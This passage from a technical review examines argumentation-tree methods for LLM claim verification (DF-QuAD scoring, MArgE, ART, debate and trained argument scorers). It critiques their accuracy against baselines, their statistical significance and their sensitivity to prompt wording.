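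A deeper tree adds a supporter and an attacker to each of the two arguments, which makes six arguments in total. The formula first adjusts each argument and then the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supporting argument (0.85) has a supporter at 0.6 and an attacker at 0.9, while the attacking argument (0.70) has a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.5:

$$0.85-0.85\times0.3=0.595\qquad 0.70+0.30\times0.3=0.79$$

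With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim now scores 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.79 − 0.595), or about 0.40, so the verdict changes from "true" to "false".

When an argument or claim has several attackers or supporters, DF-QuAD combines their strengths $v_1,\dots,v_n$ as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-v_i)$$

Two arguments of 0.7 combine to give 0.91, and four give 0.99. The trees in this experiment have only one argument on each side, so they don't need this step. In wider trees, it can shrink the gap between the sides. One supporter at 0.7 leads one attacker at 0.5 by 0.2, but four supporters at 0.7 lead four attackers at 0.5 by only about 0.05.

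### Accuracy

The table gives accuracy for selected models and the average over the seven main models and three datasets. "Neutral" trees start at 0.5, and "own-score" trees start from the model's confidence in the claim. Shallow trees have two arguments and deep trees have six.

| Dataset | Model | Direct | Confidence | Chain-of-thought | Neutral, shallow | Neutral, deep | Own-score, shallow | Own-score, deep |
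|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | Mixtral | 77% | 77% | 76% | 72% | 72% | 81% | 78% |
| TruthfulClaim | Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 74% | 78% | 68% | 68% | 73% | 73% |
| TruthfulClaim | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 78% | 81% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim | Mistral | 60% | 61% | 68% | 58% | 61% | 62% | 60% |
| StrategyClaim | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 74% | 75% | 66% | 67% | 74% | 75% |
| MedClaim | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 57% | 67% | 56% | 55% | 57% | 57% |
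| MedClaim | GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 85% | 74% | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Average | Seven main models | 66.4% | 65.7% | 68.1% | 60.4% | 61.6% | 66.0% | 65.4% |

Chain-of-thought did best on average, about two points ahead of the best type of tree. Of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, including those with GPT-4o, chain-of-thought had or tied for the highest accuracy in 13, a tree did in six, and the direct question was alone in first place in three. This count slightly favours the trees, because each combination had four tree scores and three baseline scores.

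Freedman and colleagues describe the trees as performing comparably with chain-of-thought. That is fair for the own-score trees, but the neutral trees were clearly worse. Shallow neutral trees, which count a claim as true only if its supporting argument scores higher than the attacking one, were six points below the direct question on average and 11 points below it for GPT-4o. Equal scores produce exactly 0.5, which counts as false, so ties may have lowered these trees' accuracy on true claims.

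The own-score trees avoid this loss because they begin with the confidence baseline's answer. The prompt for the starting score is the baseline prompt with the word "statement" changed to "argument". Adding two arguments raised average accuracy over the confidence baseline by only 0.3 points. Accuracy rose by about one point on TruthfulClaim and fell by about one point on MedClaim. In 15 of the 22 combinations, the two methods' accuracies were within one point of each other.

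When the starting score is poor, the tree's result is usually poor too. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 67% of the medical claims right when asked directly but only 57% when asked for a number, and both own-score trees also got 57%. The cut-off of 50 may have been wrong for its numbers, which can happen with any threshold that nobody has checked against labels. A tree that started from the model's direct answer or its P(True) might have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

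The trees also use more computation. A shallow own-score tree takes five calls: two to write the arguments, two to score them and one to score the claim. The deep version takes 13. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) gives token counts for a variant of the method on a different task. With GPT-OSS-20B, the variant used 80.5 million input tokens and 20.1 million output tokens, compared with 17.0 million and 6.6 million for the plain model. Freedman and colleagues' comparison has no baseline that uses as much computation as the trees, such as asking for confidence five times and averaging the replies.

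### When arguments can change the verdict

The DF-QuAD formula shows how strong the arguments must be to overturn a starting score. Suppose the model starts above 0.5. The verdict becomes "false" if $v_0-v_0(a-s)\le 0.5$, which means

$$a-s\;\ge\;1-\frac{0.5}{v_0}$$

For a start below 0.5, the verdict becomes "true" if

$$s-a\;>\;\frac{0.5-v_0}{1-v_0}$$

The second formula gives the same gap for a score of 0.3 as the first does for 0.7.

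Freedman and colleagues also tried the quadratic energy model. In a shallow tree, it replaces the gap $g$ between the two sides with $g^2/(1+g^2)$, which is much smaller for modest gaps. A starting score $v_0$ above 0.5 then falls to 0.5 when the gap reaches $\sqrt{2v_0-1}$.

| Starting score | Gap needed with DF-QuAD | Gap needed with quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
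| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 or 0.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Under DF-QuAD, changing a verdict never requires a gap of more than about 0.5 between the attack and support scores, but even smaller gaps can be impossible to achieve. If the Kepler claim starts at 0.71, the attack must be 0.29 stronger than the support. With the supporting argument at 0.85, even a perfect attack of 1 would lead by only 0.15, so the verdict can't change unless the supporting argument's score falls. A model that is 90% confident in a claim will keep its verdict whenever it scores its supporting argument above 0.56.

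The arguments therefore matter mainly for claims whose initial score is near 0.5, and the request for moderate scores makes such claims more common. This could be sensible, since the model's initial score would settle the easy claims and leave the hard ones to the arguments. But the request also applies to the argument scores, so the gaps between them tend to be smaller.

The two formulas produced almost the same accuracy. With a shallow neutral tree, they must give the same verdicts because both base the verdict on which argument is stronger, and their accuracies match for all seven main models on all three datasets. For shallow own-score trees, accuracy averaged 0.661 with quadratic energy and 0.660 with DF-QuAD. Accuracy was similar even though quadratic energy gives the arguments much less influence, which suggests that the arguments rarely improved the verdict. The paper does not report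 how many verdicts the arguments reversed or how many of those reversals were corrections, which would settle the question.

### Four points on 500 claims

The best result for the trees is Mixtral's 81% on TruthfulClaim, four points above the direct question. A different sample of 500 claims would have given somewhat different numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions:

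$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{500}}\approx0.018$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 3.5 points. For the difference between two independent accuracies, the variances add up:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.81\times0.19}{500}+\frac{0.77\times0.23}{500}}\approx0.026$$

This gives a gap of 4 points with a margin of 5, so the tree might be no better than the direct question.

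But the accuracies are not independent, because both methods judged the same claims. An easy claim is easy for both, and such claims reveal nothing about which method is better. Miller therefore recommends paired tests, which use the difference on each question. For true-or-false verdicts, only the claims where one method is right and the other is wrong affect the gap. If only the tree is right on $b$ claims and only the baseline is right on $c$, the standard error is

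$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

A lead of 4 points is a lead of 20 claims, which can arise in many ways:

| Only the tree right | Only the baseline right | Difference and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 4 ± 3.0 points |
| 60 | 40 | 4 ± 3.9 points |
| 90 | 70 | 4 ± 4.9 points |

The tree's lead would be statistically significant in the first two cases but not in the third. The paper gives only total accuracies, so readers can't tell which case applies. A paper that compares two methods should report $b$ and $c$, or publish the verdicts on each claim.

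Mixtral's four-point lead is the largest for any tree among 22 combinations of model and dataset, so even a paired test would need some caution. With that many comparisons, at least one could pass the usual 5% test by luck. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 22. A lead of 20 claims would pass this stricter test only if the two methods disagreed on no more than about 42 claims.

Freedman and colleagues' pilot experiment gives a further check. It used 200 other claims from TruthfulClaim, and Mixtral answered them with the same prompts:

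| Mixtral on TruthfulClaim | Direct | Confidence | Own-score tree, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 200 claims | 0.810 | 0.745 | 0.795 |
| Main experiment, 500 claims | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Both together | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The direct question did better than the tree in the pilot but worse in the main experiment. Across all 700 claims, the tree's lead over the direct question shrinks to about 2.4 points. The tree led the confidence baseline by 5 and 4 points in the two samples, so the arguments probably helped Mixtral on these claims. The pilot figures are slightly too high for all three methods because the researchers used the same results to choose the prompts.

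In one of Miller's examples, a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two methods, assuming their scores are moderately correlated and contain no random variation from sampling. Under the same assumptions, 500 questions can detect a difference of about 4.2 points. If each method instead gives one randomly sampled answer per question, that figure rises to about 8.4 points under Miller's other example assumptions. These examples assume particular spreads of difficulty, so the numbers for real claims will differ. But most of the gaps between the trees and the baselines are smaller than 4.2 points.

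Researchers can reduce the noise by sampling several answers to each claim or, for direct questions, by using the probability the model assigns to the correct verdict. Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make accuracy vary more between claims. Small tests also need a different method for calculating error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, based on the central limit theorem, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. The 200-claim pilots are close to that limit.

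### Three wordings of the same question

Freedman and colleagues ran a pilot to choose the prompts. They wrote three versions of each baseline prompt. They produced the first mostly with ChatGPT, cast the model as an analyst in the second, and based the third on OPRO, a technique in which language models search for better prompt wordings. They tested the versions on Mistral and Mixtral with 200 claims from each of two datasets.

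| Model | Dataset | Method | ChatGPT wording | Analyst wording | OPRO wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | TruthfulClaim | Direct | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.670 |
| Mixtral | TruthfulClaim | Chain-of-thought | 0.760 | 0.755 | 0.685 |
| Mixtral | StrategyClaim | Direct | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.550 |
| Mixtral | StrategyClaim | Chain-of-thought | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.580 |
| Mistral | TruthfulClaim | Direct | 0.625 | 0.665 | 0.680 |
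| Mistral | TruthfulClaim | Chain-of-thought | 0.685 | 0.710 | 0.650 |
| Mistral | StrategyClaim | Direct | 0.560 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| Mistral | StrategyClaim | Chain-of-thought | 0.640 | 0.620 | 0.615 |

For Mixtral on TruthfulClaim, the accuracy of a direct question ranged from 67.0% to 81.5% depending on the wording. The 14.5-point gap is too large to be sampling error, even with 200 claims, and is more than three times the tree's best lead in the main experiment. Mixtral's shallow own-score tree scored 79.5% in the same pilot, so the choice of baseline wording determines whether the tree looks 12.5 points better (with the OPRO wording) or 1.5 points worse (with the analyst wording).

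No wording was best in every case. On TruthfulClaim, the OPRO wording was by far the worst direct question for Mixtral but the best for Mistral. Freedman and colleagues used the analyst wording for all the baselines because it had the highest average. That is a reasonable rule, and fairer than using the first prompt that comes to mind.

However, Freedman and colleagues had more chances to find a good prompt for the trees than for the baselines. They combined three prompts for writing arguments with three for scoring them, which gave nine versions of the tree. They chose the prompts using only Mistral and Mixtral, which account for four of the six combinations in which a tree came first. This is what we would expect if the prompts suited the models they were chosen on, though it could be a coincidence.

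The choice of prompts may also have lowered the accuracy of the neutral trees. The chosen pair was the best for own-score trees in the pilot, with an average accuracy of 0.675, but neutral trees averaged only 0.613 with it. They reached 0.638 with another pair, still below the 0.669 for a direct question, so better prompts would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it.

Other studies suggest that a range as wide as Mixtral's is unusual when researchers read the answers carefully. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six test sets, using 12 prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model read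 the written answers and judged whether they were right.

Freedman and colleagues forced the open models to answer direct questions with only "true" or "false", which could explain part of Mixtral's range. If the OPRO wording made Mixtral likely to begin its reply with something else, the forced verdict might have differed from the one it would have written. Chain-of-thought, which lets the model write freely in the first call, varied less for Mixtral, with a range of 7.5 points on TruthfulClaim. This explanation is a guess, since the paper has no test of the same prompts with unrestricted answers.

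Accuracy can also stay stable while many answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded the questions but not the instructions. It used automatic checks to remove rewordings that changed the meaning, and had its 13 models answer without random sampling. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 was right on 52.3% of the original questions. Scoring each question by its most common result across all wordings gave 52.7%. Yet for 16.5% of the questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common one, and for 30.8%, at least two wordings led to different results.

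Hua and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. When people checked a sample of the answers, correctness was the same under all 12 prompts for 73% of the questions and changed at least once for the other 27%. Someone checking a single claim may therefore get a right or wrong answer depending on the prompt, even if the model's average accuracy barely moves. In a comparison between methods, these changes also add disagreements that argument trees didn't cause. A useful control is to reword the baseline prompt and count how many verdicts change, then see whether the tree changes more of them or changes them for the better.

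### Explanation and contestability

Freedman and colleagues wanted to raise accuracy, but they argue that the main benefits of an ArgLLM are that people can see how it reached its verdict and can correct it. Once the arguments have their scores, the formula determines the verdict, whereas a chain-of-thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

In one example, Mixtral's tree wrongly labels a StrategyClaim item false. The attacking argument scores 0.9 but relies on a fallacy. When a user lowers its score to 0.5, the verdict changes to "true". In another example, adding a supporting argument has the same effect. Arguing with a chatbot might also change its answer, but a good objection isn't guaranteed to move the answer in the right direction.

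Freedman and colleagues prove such a guarantee for DF-QuAD. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers is therefore pro. Adding a pro argument, or raising the score of an existing one, can never lower the claim's final score, and doing the same with a con argument can never raise it.

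The guarantee covers only the direction of the change, and the change can be zero. For example, if the claim's starting score is 1 and the support is stronger than the attack, strengthening the support has no effect. Freedman and colleagues show that quadratic energy avoids most such cases. Neither formula distinguishes good corrections from bad ones, so a mistaken user can overturn a correct verdict just as easily.

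The most accurate trees are also less open to challenge than the examples suggest. They start from the model's own confidence in the claim, which the tree doesn't explain. If a claim starts at 0.9, a user can reverse the verdict only by changing the arguments enough to create a gap of 0.44 between the two sides, or by changing the starting score directly, which amounts to overruling the model. Neutral trees avoid this problem because their verdicts depend entirely on the arguments, but they were about five points less accurate than the own-score trees in the main experiment. In a later version, described in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) fixed the starting score at 0.5 and trained models to write and score better arguments.

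The 2024 experiment did not include a user study, so it doesn't show whether people find the arguments useful or whether their corrections make verdicts more accurate. Freedman and colleagues list human evaluation as future work. Dejl, Gorur and Toni have since built a website where users can adjust scores with a slider and add their own arguments, but their description of it, *ArgLLM-App* (2026), reports no test with users.

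## Later argument and debate systems against stronger baselines

At best, the 2024 argument trees did about as well as plain prompts. The argument scores may have been poor, a single small model may have generated too little material for the arguments, and the models had no training in arguing about claims. Later researchers worked on each of these problems, often with the same three sets of 500 claims. Their baselines also changed, so higher accuracy in a later paper doesn't always mean the arguments got better.

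### Other ways to score arguments

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, kept the trees but replaced the arguments' written scores. They tried three measures of uncertainty, each based on how much ten versions of a text written by the model disagree with each other.

- Semantic entropy works as in Podolak and Verma's test, except that it adds up the probabilities of the versions in each group instead of counting them.
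- Eccentricity estimates how strongly each version implies the others. It uses these similarities to place the versions as points in space, with similar texts close together, and measures how far the points lie from their centre.
- LUQ, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, also takes contradictions into account. For each pair of versions, a separate model gives one score for implication, $l_e$, and one for contradiction, $l_c$. The similarity of the pair is $e^{l_e}/(e^{l_e}+e^{l_c})$, so scores of 2 and 0 give 0.88. A low average similarity means high uncertainty.

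Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini with shallow and deep trees and with both kinds of starting score, which made 36 settings. Written scores gave the highest accuracy in 25 settings, including one tie, and were not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. LUQ was best in 10, and semantic entropy and eccentricity in one each. (The paper calls the written score "direct prompting", but it is a score for an argument and not a direct question about the claim.)

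The starting score hides much of the difference. The three alternatives need text that the model has generated, so they can't score a supplied claim. In the own-score trees, the claim therefore starts from a written score whichever method scores the arguments. These are average accuracies over the three datasets and both depths:

| Argument score | Open models, neutral start | Open models, own-score start | GPT-4o mini, neutral start | GPT-4o mini, own-score start |
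|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 62.2% | 64.6% | 68.8% | 75.7% |
| Semantic entropy | 54.3% | 63.7% | – | – |
| Eccentricity | 50.1% | 61.4% | 52.2% | 70.5% |
| LUQ | 56.8% | 64.1% | 58.8% | 73.4% |

Written scores were best in 16 of the 18 settings with a neutral start, where the verdict depends only on the arguments, but in only 9 of the 18 own-score settings. Eccentricity did little better than guessing with a neutral start. Semantic entropy has no results for GPT-4o mini because the software could not get the token probabilities it needed.

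One likely reason is that the alternatives measure whether a model would write the same argument again. A model may repeat one bad argument ten times, or write ten different arguments because a claim has many flaws. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest that agreement between samples is hard to measure when the texts are long and contentious.

Zhou and colleagues also had to convert the alternative scores to a scale from 0 to 1. They sorted the scores into 20 groups of equal size and spaced the groups evenly along the scale. This gives a twentieth of the arguments the lowest score and a twentieth the highest, even if all of them are about equally good. They think the conversion probably hurt the alternatives. They also used small models and ran each setting only once, so LUQ might do better with larger models or a better conversion.

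Written scores had a smaller lead in calibration, with the best Brier score in 18 of the 36 settings. For Gemma 2 on MedClaim, they had the worst Brier score in all four settings. Those scores were between 0.297 and 0.353, worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every claim a score of 0.5.

The experiment also corrected a mistake in the 2024 prompts. The original prompt asked for an attacking argument only if the claim had some chance of being true, so a model that was certain a claim was false could decline to attack it. Correcting this changed GPT-4o mini's accuracy on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim by about two points or less, so the mistake does not explain why the original trees failed to beat plain prompts. Zhou and colleagues did not test plain prompts, so their results show which score to use inside a tree but not whether using a tree is better than asking directly.

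### Arguments from several models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines arguments from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. Each model writes up to three arguments for or against the claim and, in the deep version, up to three more about each of those. A program then merges the models' argument trees, either by keeping every argument or by combining those with similar meanings. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, scores each argument with one of seven labels, from "certain" (0.95) to "uncertain" (0.05). The claim starts at either 0.5 or a score from GPT-4o mini, and DF-QuAD calculates its final score.

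| System | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, neutral start, shallow | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, direct question | 79.6% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, chain-of-thought | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini rates the claim, shallow | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini rates the claim, deep | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

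GPT-4o mini alone is the most important baseline here. MArgE improves accuracy by 11 to 16 points over the small models, but compared with GPT-4o mini, its best variants gain 3.5 points on TruthfulClaim and 1.0 on StrategyClaim, and lose 2.7 on MedClaim. If we treat the accuracies as independent, the 3.5-point gain has a margin of error of almost 5 points.

Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim added 13.3 points on average. With a neutral start, GPT-4o mini still scored every argument the weaker models wrote, but the verdicts were 9 to 18 points less accurate than its own chain-of-thought verdicts.

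The comparison still lacks one baseline, GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim without any arguments. The prompt for this rating tells the model to think step by step and choose one of five labels from "true" (0.95) to "false" (0.05), so it differs from both plain prompts. The arguments would have added almost nothing if the rating alone got 83% on TruthfulClaim, but a lot if it got 78%. Ng and colleagues had already collected these ratings for every claim, so they could have reported this baseline without collecting more data.

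As in the original own-score trees, the arguments matter mainly when the starting score is near 0.5. If GPT-4o mini labels a claim "true", the attack has to exceed the support by 0.47 to overturn it. Most of MArgE's gains may therefore come from claims labelled "uncertain", but the paper does not break down its results by label.

### Debate against the judge alone

Ng and colleagues also tested debates in which two of the small models argue for three rounds and GPT-4o mini reads the transcript and decides. One debater defends the true answer and the other opposes it. The table shows the four ways of assigning roles to Llama and Phi:

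| Who starts | Who defends the true answer | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 82.2% | 76.2% | 66.4% |
| Phi | Llama | 84.2% | 79.6% | 63.0% |
| Llama | Phi | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.4% |
| Phi | Phi | 59.4% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Accuracy on TruthfulClaim ranged from 59.4% to 84.2%, depending mostly on which model argued the true side. Someone checking an unfamiliar claim can't assign the better debater to the true side without already knowing the answer, so the average over all role assignments is a more realistic estimate. Across the three pairs of models, that average was 74.0% on TruthfulClaim, 68.9% on StrategyClaim and 60.7% on MedClaim, well below GPT-4o mini alone in each case. Only 6 of the 36 debate results beat the judge's own chain-of-thought accuracy.

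MArgE was less sensitive to such choices, but it had the stronger model read much more text. These are the average numbers of tokens per claim when each system used two small models:

| System | GPT-4o mini: input | GPT-4o mini: output | Small models: input | Small models: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 490 | 237 | 1,749 | 285 |
| MArgE, shallow | 3,830 | 100 | 589 | 182 |
| MArgE, deep | 12,449 | 325 | 2,019 | 708 |

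MArgE scores each argument in a separate request, so most of its input is repeated text. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments together would cut GPT-4o mini's input by 70%, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy. They give no token counts for GPT-4o mini alone, but a direct question with a one-word answer takes only a few dozen tokens.

The debaters in this test were much weaker than the judge, which may be why they misled it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports this explanation with tests on code and logic problems. Debate did better than having one model argue for an answer, but only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Three of the five pairs of models met these conditions. A single critique without rebuttals provided most of the benefit, so it would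 make a low-compute baseline for longer debates.

Strong debaters do not guarantee an improvement either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about science and technology. Each judge chose between two statements before reading the debate and again afterwards, so the judge's first choice was the baseline.

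| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, but Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, which left more room for improvement.

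A single model given the same amount of computation as a debate can do just as well. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best debate reached 87.0%, while the model that supplied its debaters reached 87.8% alone with the same token budget. Debate did better in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), beating single models in 19 of 21 settings, by an average of 7 points. But the larger model that judged those debates scored 79.2% alone, so a debate has to beat that figure, and not just the debaters' own accuracy, to justify the extra computation.

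### Tournaments and a stronger judge

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, changed how the arguments compete. One model writes arguments for and against the claim. A judge model scores each argument from 0 to 1, as in the original trees, but also compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and says which is stronger. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from the results of their games, turns the wins and losses into strengths $\theta$:

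$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{\theta_a}{\theta_a+\theta_b}$$

The strengths add up to 1. The argument's final score is halfway between its strength and its original score $\tau$:

$$\tau'=0.5\,\tau+0.5\,\theta$$

Suppose the supporting argument scores 0.8 and the attacking argument scores 0.7. A neutral tree would give the claim a score of 0.55 and classify it as true. If the judge then picks the attacking argument, that argument gets a strength of 1 and the supporting argument gets 0. This raises the attacking argument's score to 0.85 and lowers the supporting argument's to 0.40. The claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.40), or about 0.28.

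The main experiment had only one argument on each side, so each tournament was a single comparison. If the claim starts at 0.5, the preferred argument always determines the verdict, except in a tie or when the original scores are 0 and 1. The method then amounts to asking a model which of two short arguments is stronger.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested four smaller models (two Llama models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) and the larger Llama 3.3 70B. For the smaller models, the judge was either the same model or the 70B model. The first five rows give averages over the four smaller models.

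| System | MedClaim | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, direct question | 54.0% | 58.0% | 65.6% |
| Smaller models, chain-of-thought | 56.6% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| ART, smaller model as its own judge | 55.1% | 59.7% | 63.4% |
| Original trees, 70B judge | 59.6% | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| ART, 70B judge | 62.0% | 68.2% | 72.5% |
| 70B model, direct question | 76.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
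| 70B model, chain-of-thought | 74.3% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| ART, 70B model in every role | 69.0% | 75.8% | 79.4% |

Most of ART's gain over plain prompting comes from the stronger judge. When the smaller models judged their own arguments, ART beat the better of the two plain prompts in only 1 of 12 cases, compared with 7 of 12 with the 70B judge. Changing the judge raised ART's average accuracy by 8 points. Adding the comparisons to the original trees raised average accuracy by 2 points with the smaller judges and 4 with the 70B judge. The comparisons therefore seem to improve the trees, but usually not enough to beat plain prompts to the same model.

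If the 70B model is available as a judge, asking it directly is simpler and more accurate than using ART. Its direct answers were more accurate than every ART result on all three datasets, including those from wider and deeper trees. When it filled every role in the tree, its accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower than with a direct question. Wadhwa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ART consistently outperforms both plain prompts.

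The smallest ART tree takes five model calls: two to write the arguments, two to score them and one to compare them. A tree with two arguments per side takes 12 calls, and adding a second level raises that to 60. Extra depth did not help. On TruthfulQA, adding a second level to a tree with one argument per side lowered the 70B model's accuracy from 79.4% to 63.0%.

### How many answers the arguments correct

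*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, November 2026) allows a closer comparison between trees and their starting scores. It used 2,186 questions about real debates and discussions, such as which side won over more of the audience. The model read the transcript with the outcome removed, so the task differs from judging a claim without evidence, but the baselines are unusually complete.

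| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct question | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chain-of-thought | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, majority of five answers | 76.4% |
| Original trees, neutral start, shallow | 65.7% |
| Original trees, neutral start, deep | 64.6% |
| New trees, neutral start | 74.8% |
| New trees, starting from DeepSeek's own score | 75.3% |
| Perplexity Decider, direct question | 77.0% |
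| New trees, starting from Decider's score | 78.4% |

The new trees base their arguments on what each speaker said and score an argument's validity separately from how well it supports or attacks its target. With DeepSeek in every role, they were about a point more accurate than its direct answers but less accurate than chain-of-thought and the majority vote. The highest accuracy required Decider, a model that returns scores for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, and Decider was already more accurate than DeepSeek. The original trees did very badly, but Han and colleagues ran them only with a neutral start, which was also the weaker version in 2024.

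When the arguments started from Decider's score, they produced about 31 more correct answers than Decider alone. Han and colleagues also counted corrections and new errors, which the 2024 paper did not. Where Decider's confidence was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 answers and made 33 correct answers wrong. All of the net gain therefore came from questions where Decider's confidence was below 80%. A system could use less computation by keeping Decider's high-confidence answers and building trees only for the rest.

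### Training a model to argue

In their 2026 follow-up to the original trees, Freedman and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write and score arguments, a method they call inference-time argumentation. The model can write any number of arguments on each side, and every claim starts with a score of 0.5. A final score of up to one third means "false", at least two thirds means "true", and anything in between means "uncertain".

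The scorer can learn from labelled claims without anyone labelling the arguments. It scores the arguments, DF-QuAD calculates the claim's score $\hat v$, and the training penalty is $(\hat v-v)^2$, where $v$ is 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. For example, if a false claim has a supporting argument scored 0.8 and an attacking argument scored 0.6, the claim scores 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the supporting argument's score and raising the attacking argument's score. Before this training, the scorer learns to copy the scores that Qwen writes. Some versions also learn to rank arguments by quality and to give paraphrases the same score.

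Freedman and colleagues trained the argument writer by reinforcement learning. The reward is highest when the writer's arguments put the claim's score in the right range, and it decreases as the score gets further from that range.

The direct predictors also use Qwen3-8B and answer "true", "false" or "uncertain" without building a tree. One is untuned, and the other two were trained on 1,000 labelled claims, one by imitating the correct labels and the other by reinforcement learning that rewards a correct label. One test set has 750 claims, split about evenly among the three labels. The other has 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, most of them false, so the table gives balanced accuracy for that set. Guessing would score about 33% on either set.

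| System | 750 claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, untuned | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct, fine-tuned on labels | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct, reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Tree, every argument scored 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Tree, written scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Trained writer, written scores | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Scorer trained on Qwen's arguments: copying only | 58.3% | 40.8% |
| Scorer trained on Qwen's arguments: verdict training | 58.8% | 41.5% |
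| Scorer trained on Qwen's arguments: verdicts, ranking and paraphrases | 59.0% | 47.1% |
| Scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments: copying only | 58.8% | 41.0% |
| Scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments: verdict training | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments: verdicts, ranking and paraphrases | 58.4% | 46.6% |
| Trained writer, Qwen-argument scorer with all training | 58.1% | 46.8% |
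| Trained writer, GPT-5-argument scorer with verdict training | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Training improved the trees. The scorer that learned to predict verdicts from GPT-5's arguments beat written scores by 9 points on the 750 claims and by 5 points on AVeriTeC. Training the writer helped much less, and adding a trained writer to the best scorer slightly lowered accuracy.

The best tree and the best direct predictor performed about equally well. The tree was 1.8 points ahead on the 750 claims and 1.4 points behind on AVeriTeC. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 3 points either way, so neither gap is convincing. Without the fine-tuned predictor in the comparison, the tree's lead on the 750 claims would have been 4.2 points.

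The best scorer learned from 499 of the 1,000 labelled claims and from arguments about them by GPT-5, a much stronger model, while the direct predictors had all 1,000 claims and labels but no arguments. With verdict training on Qwen's own arguments, the tree did worse than the untuned direct predictor on both test sets. GPT-5's arguments may have been better examples to learn from. Fine-tuning a direct predictor on short explanations by GPT-5 would test whether the tree itself contributed anything.

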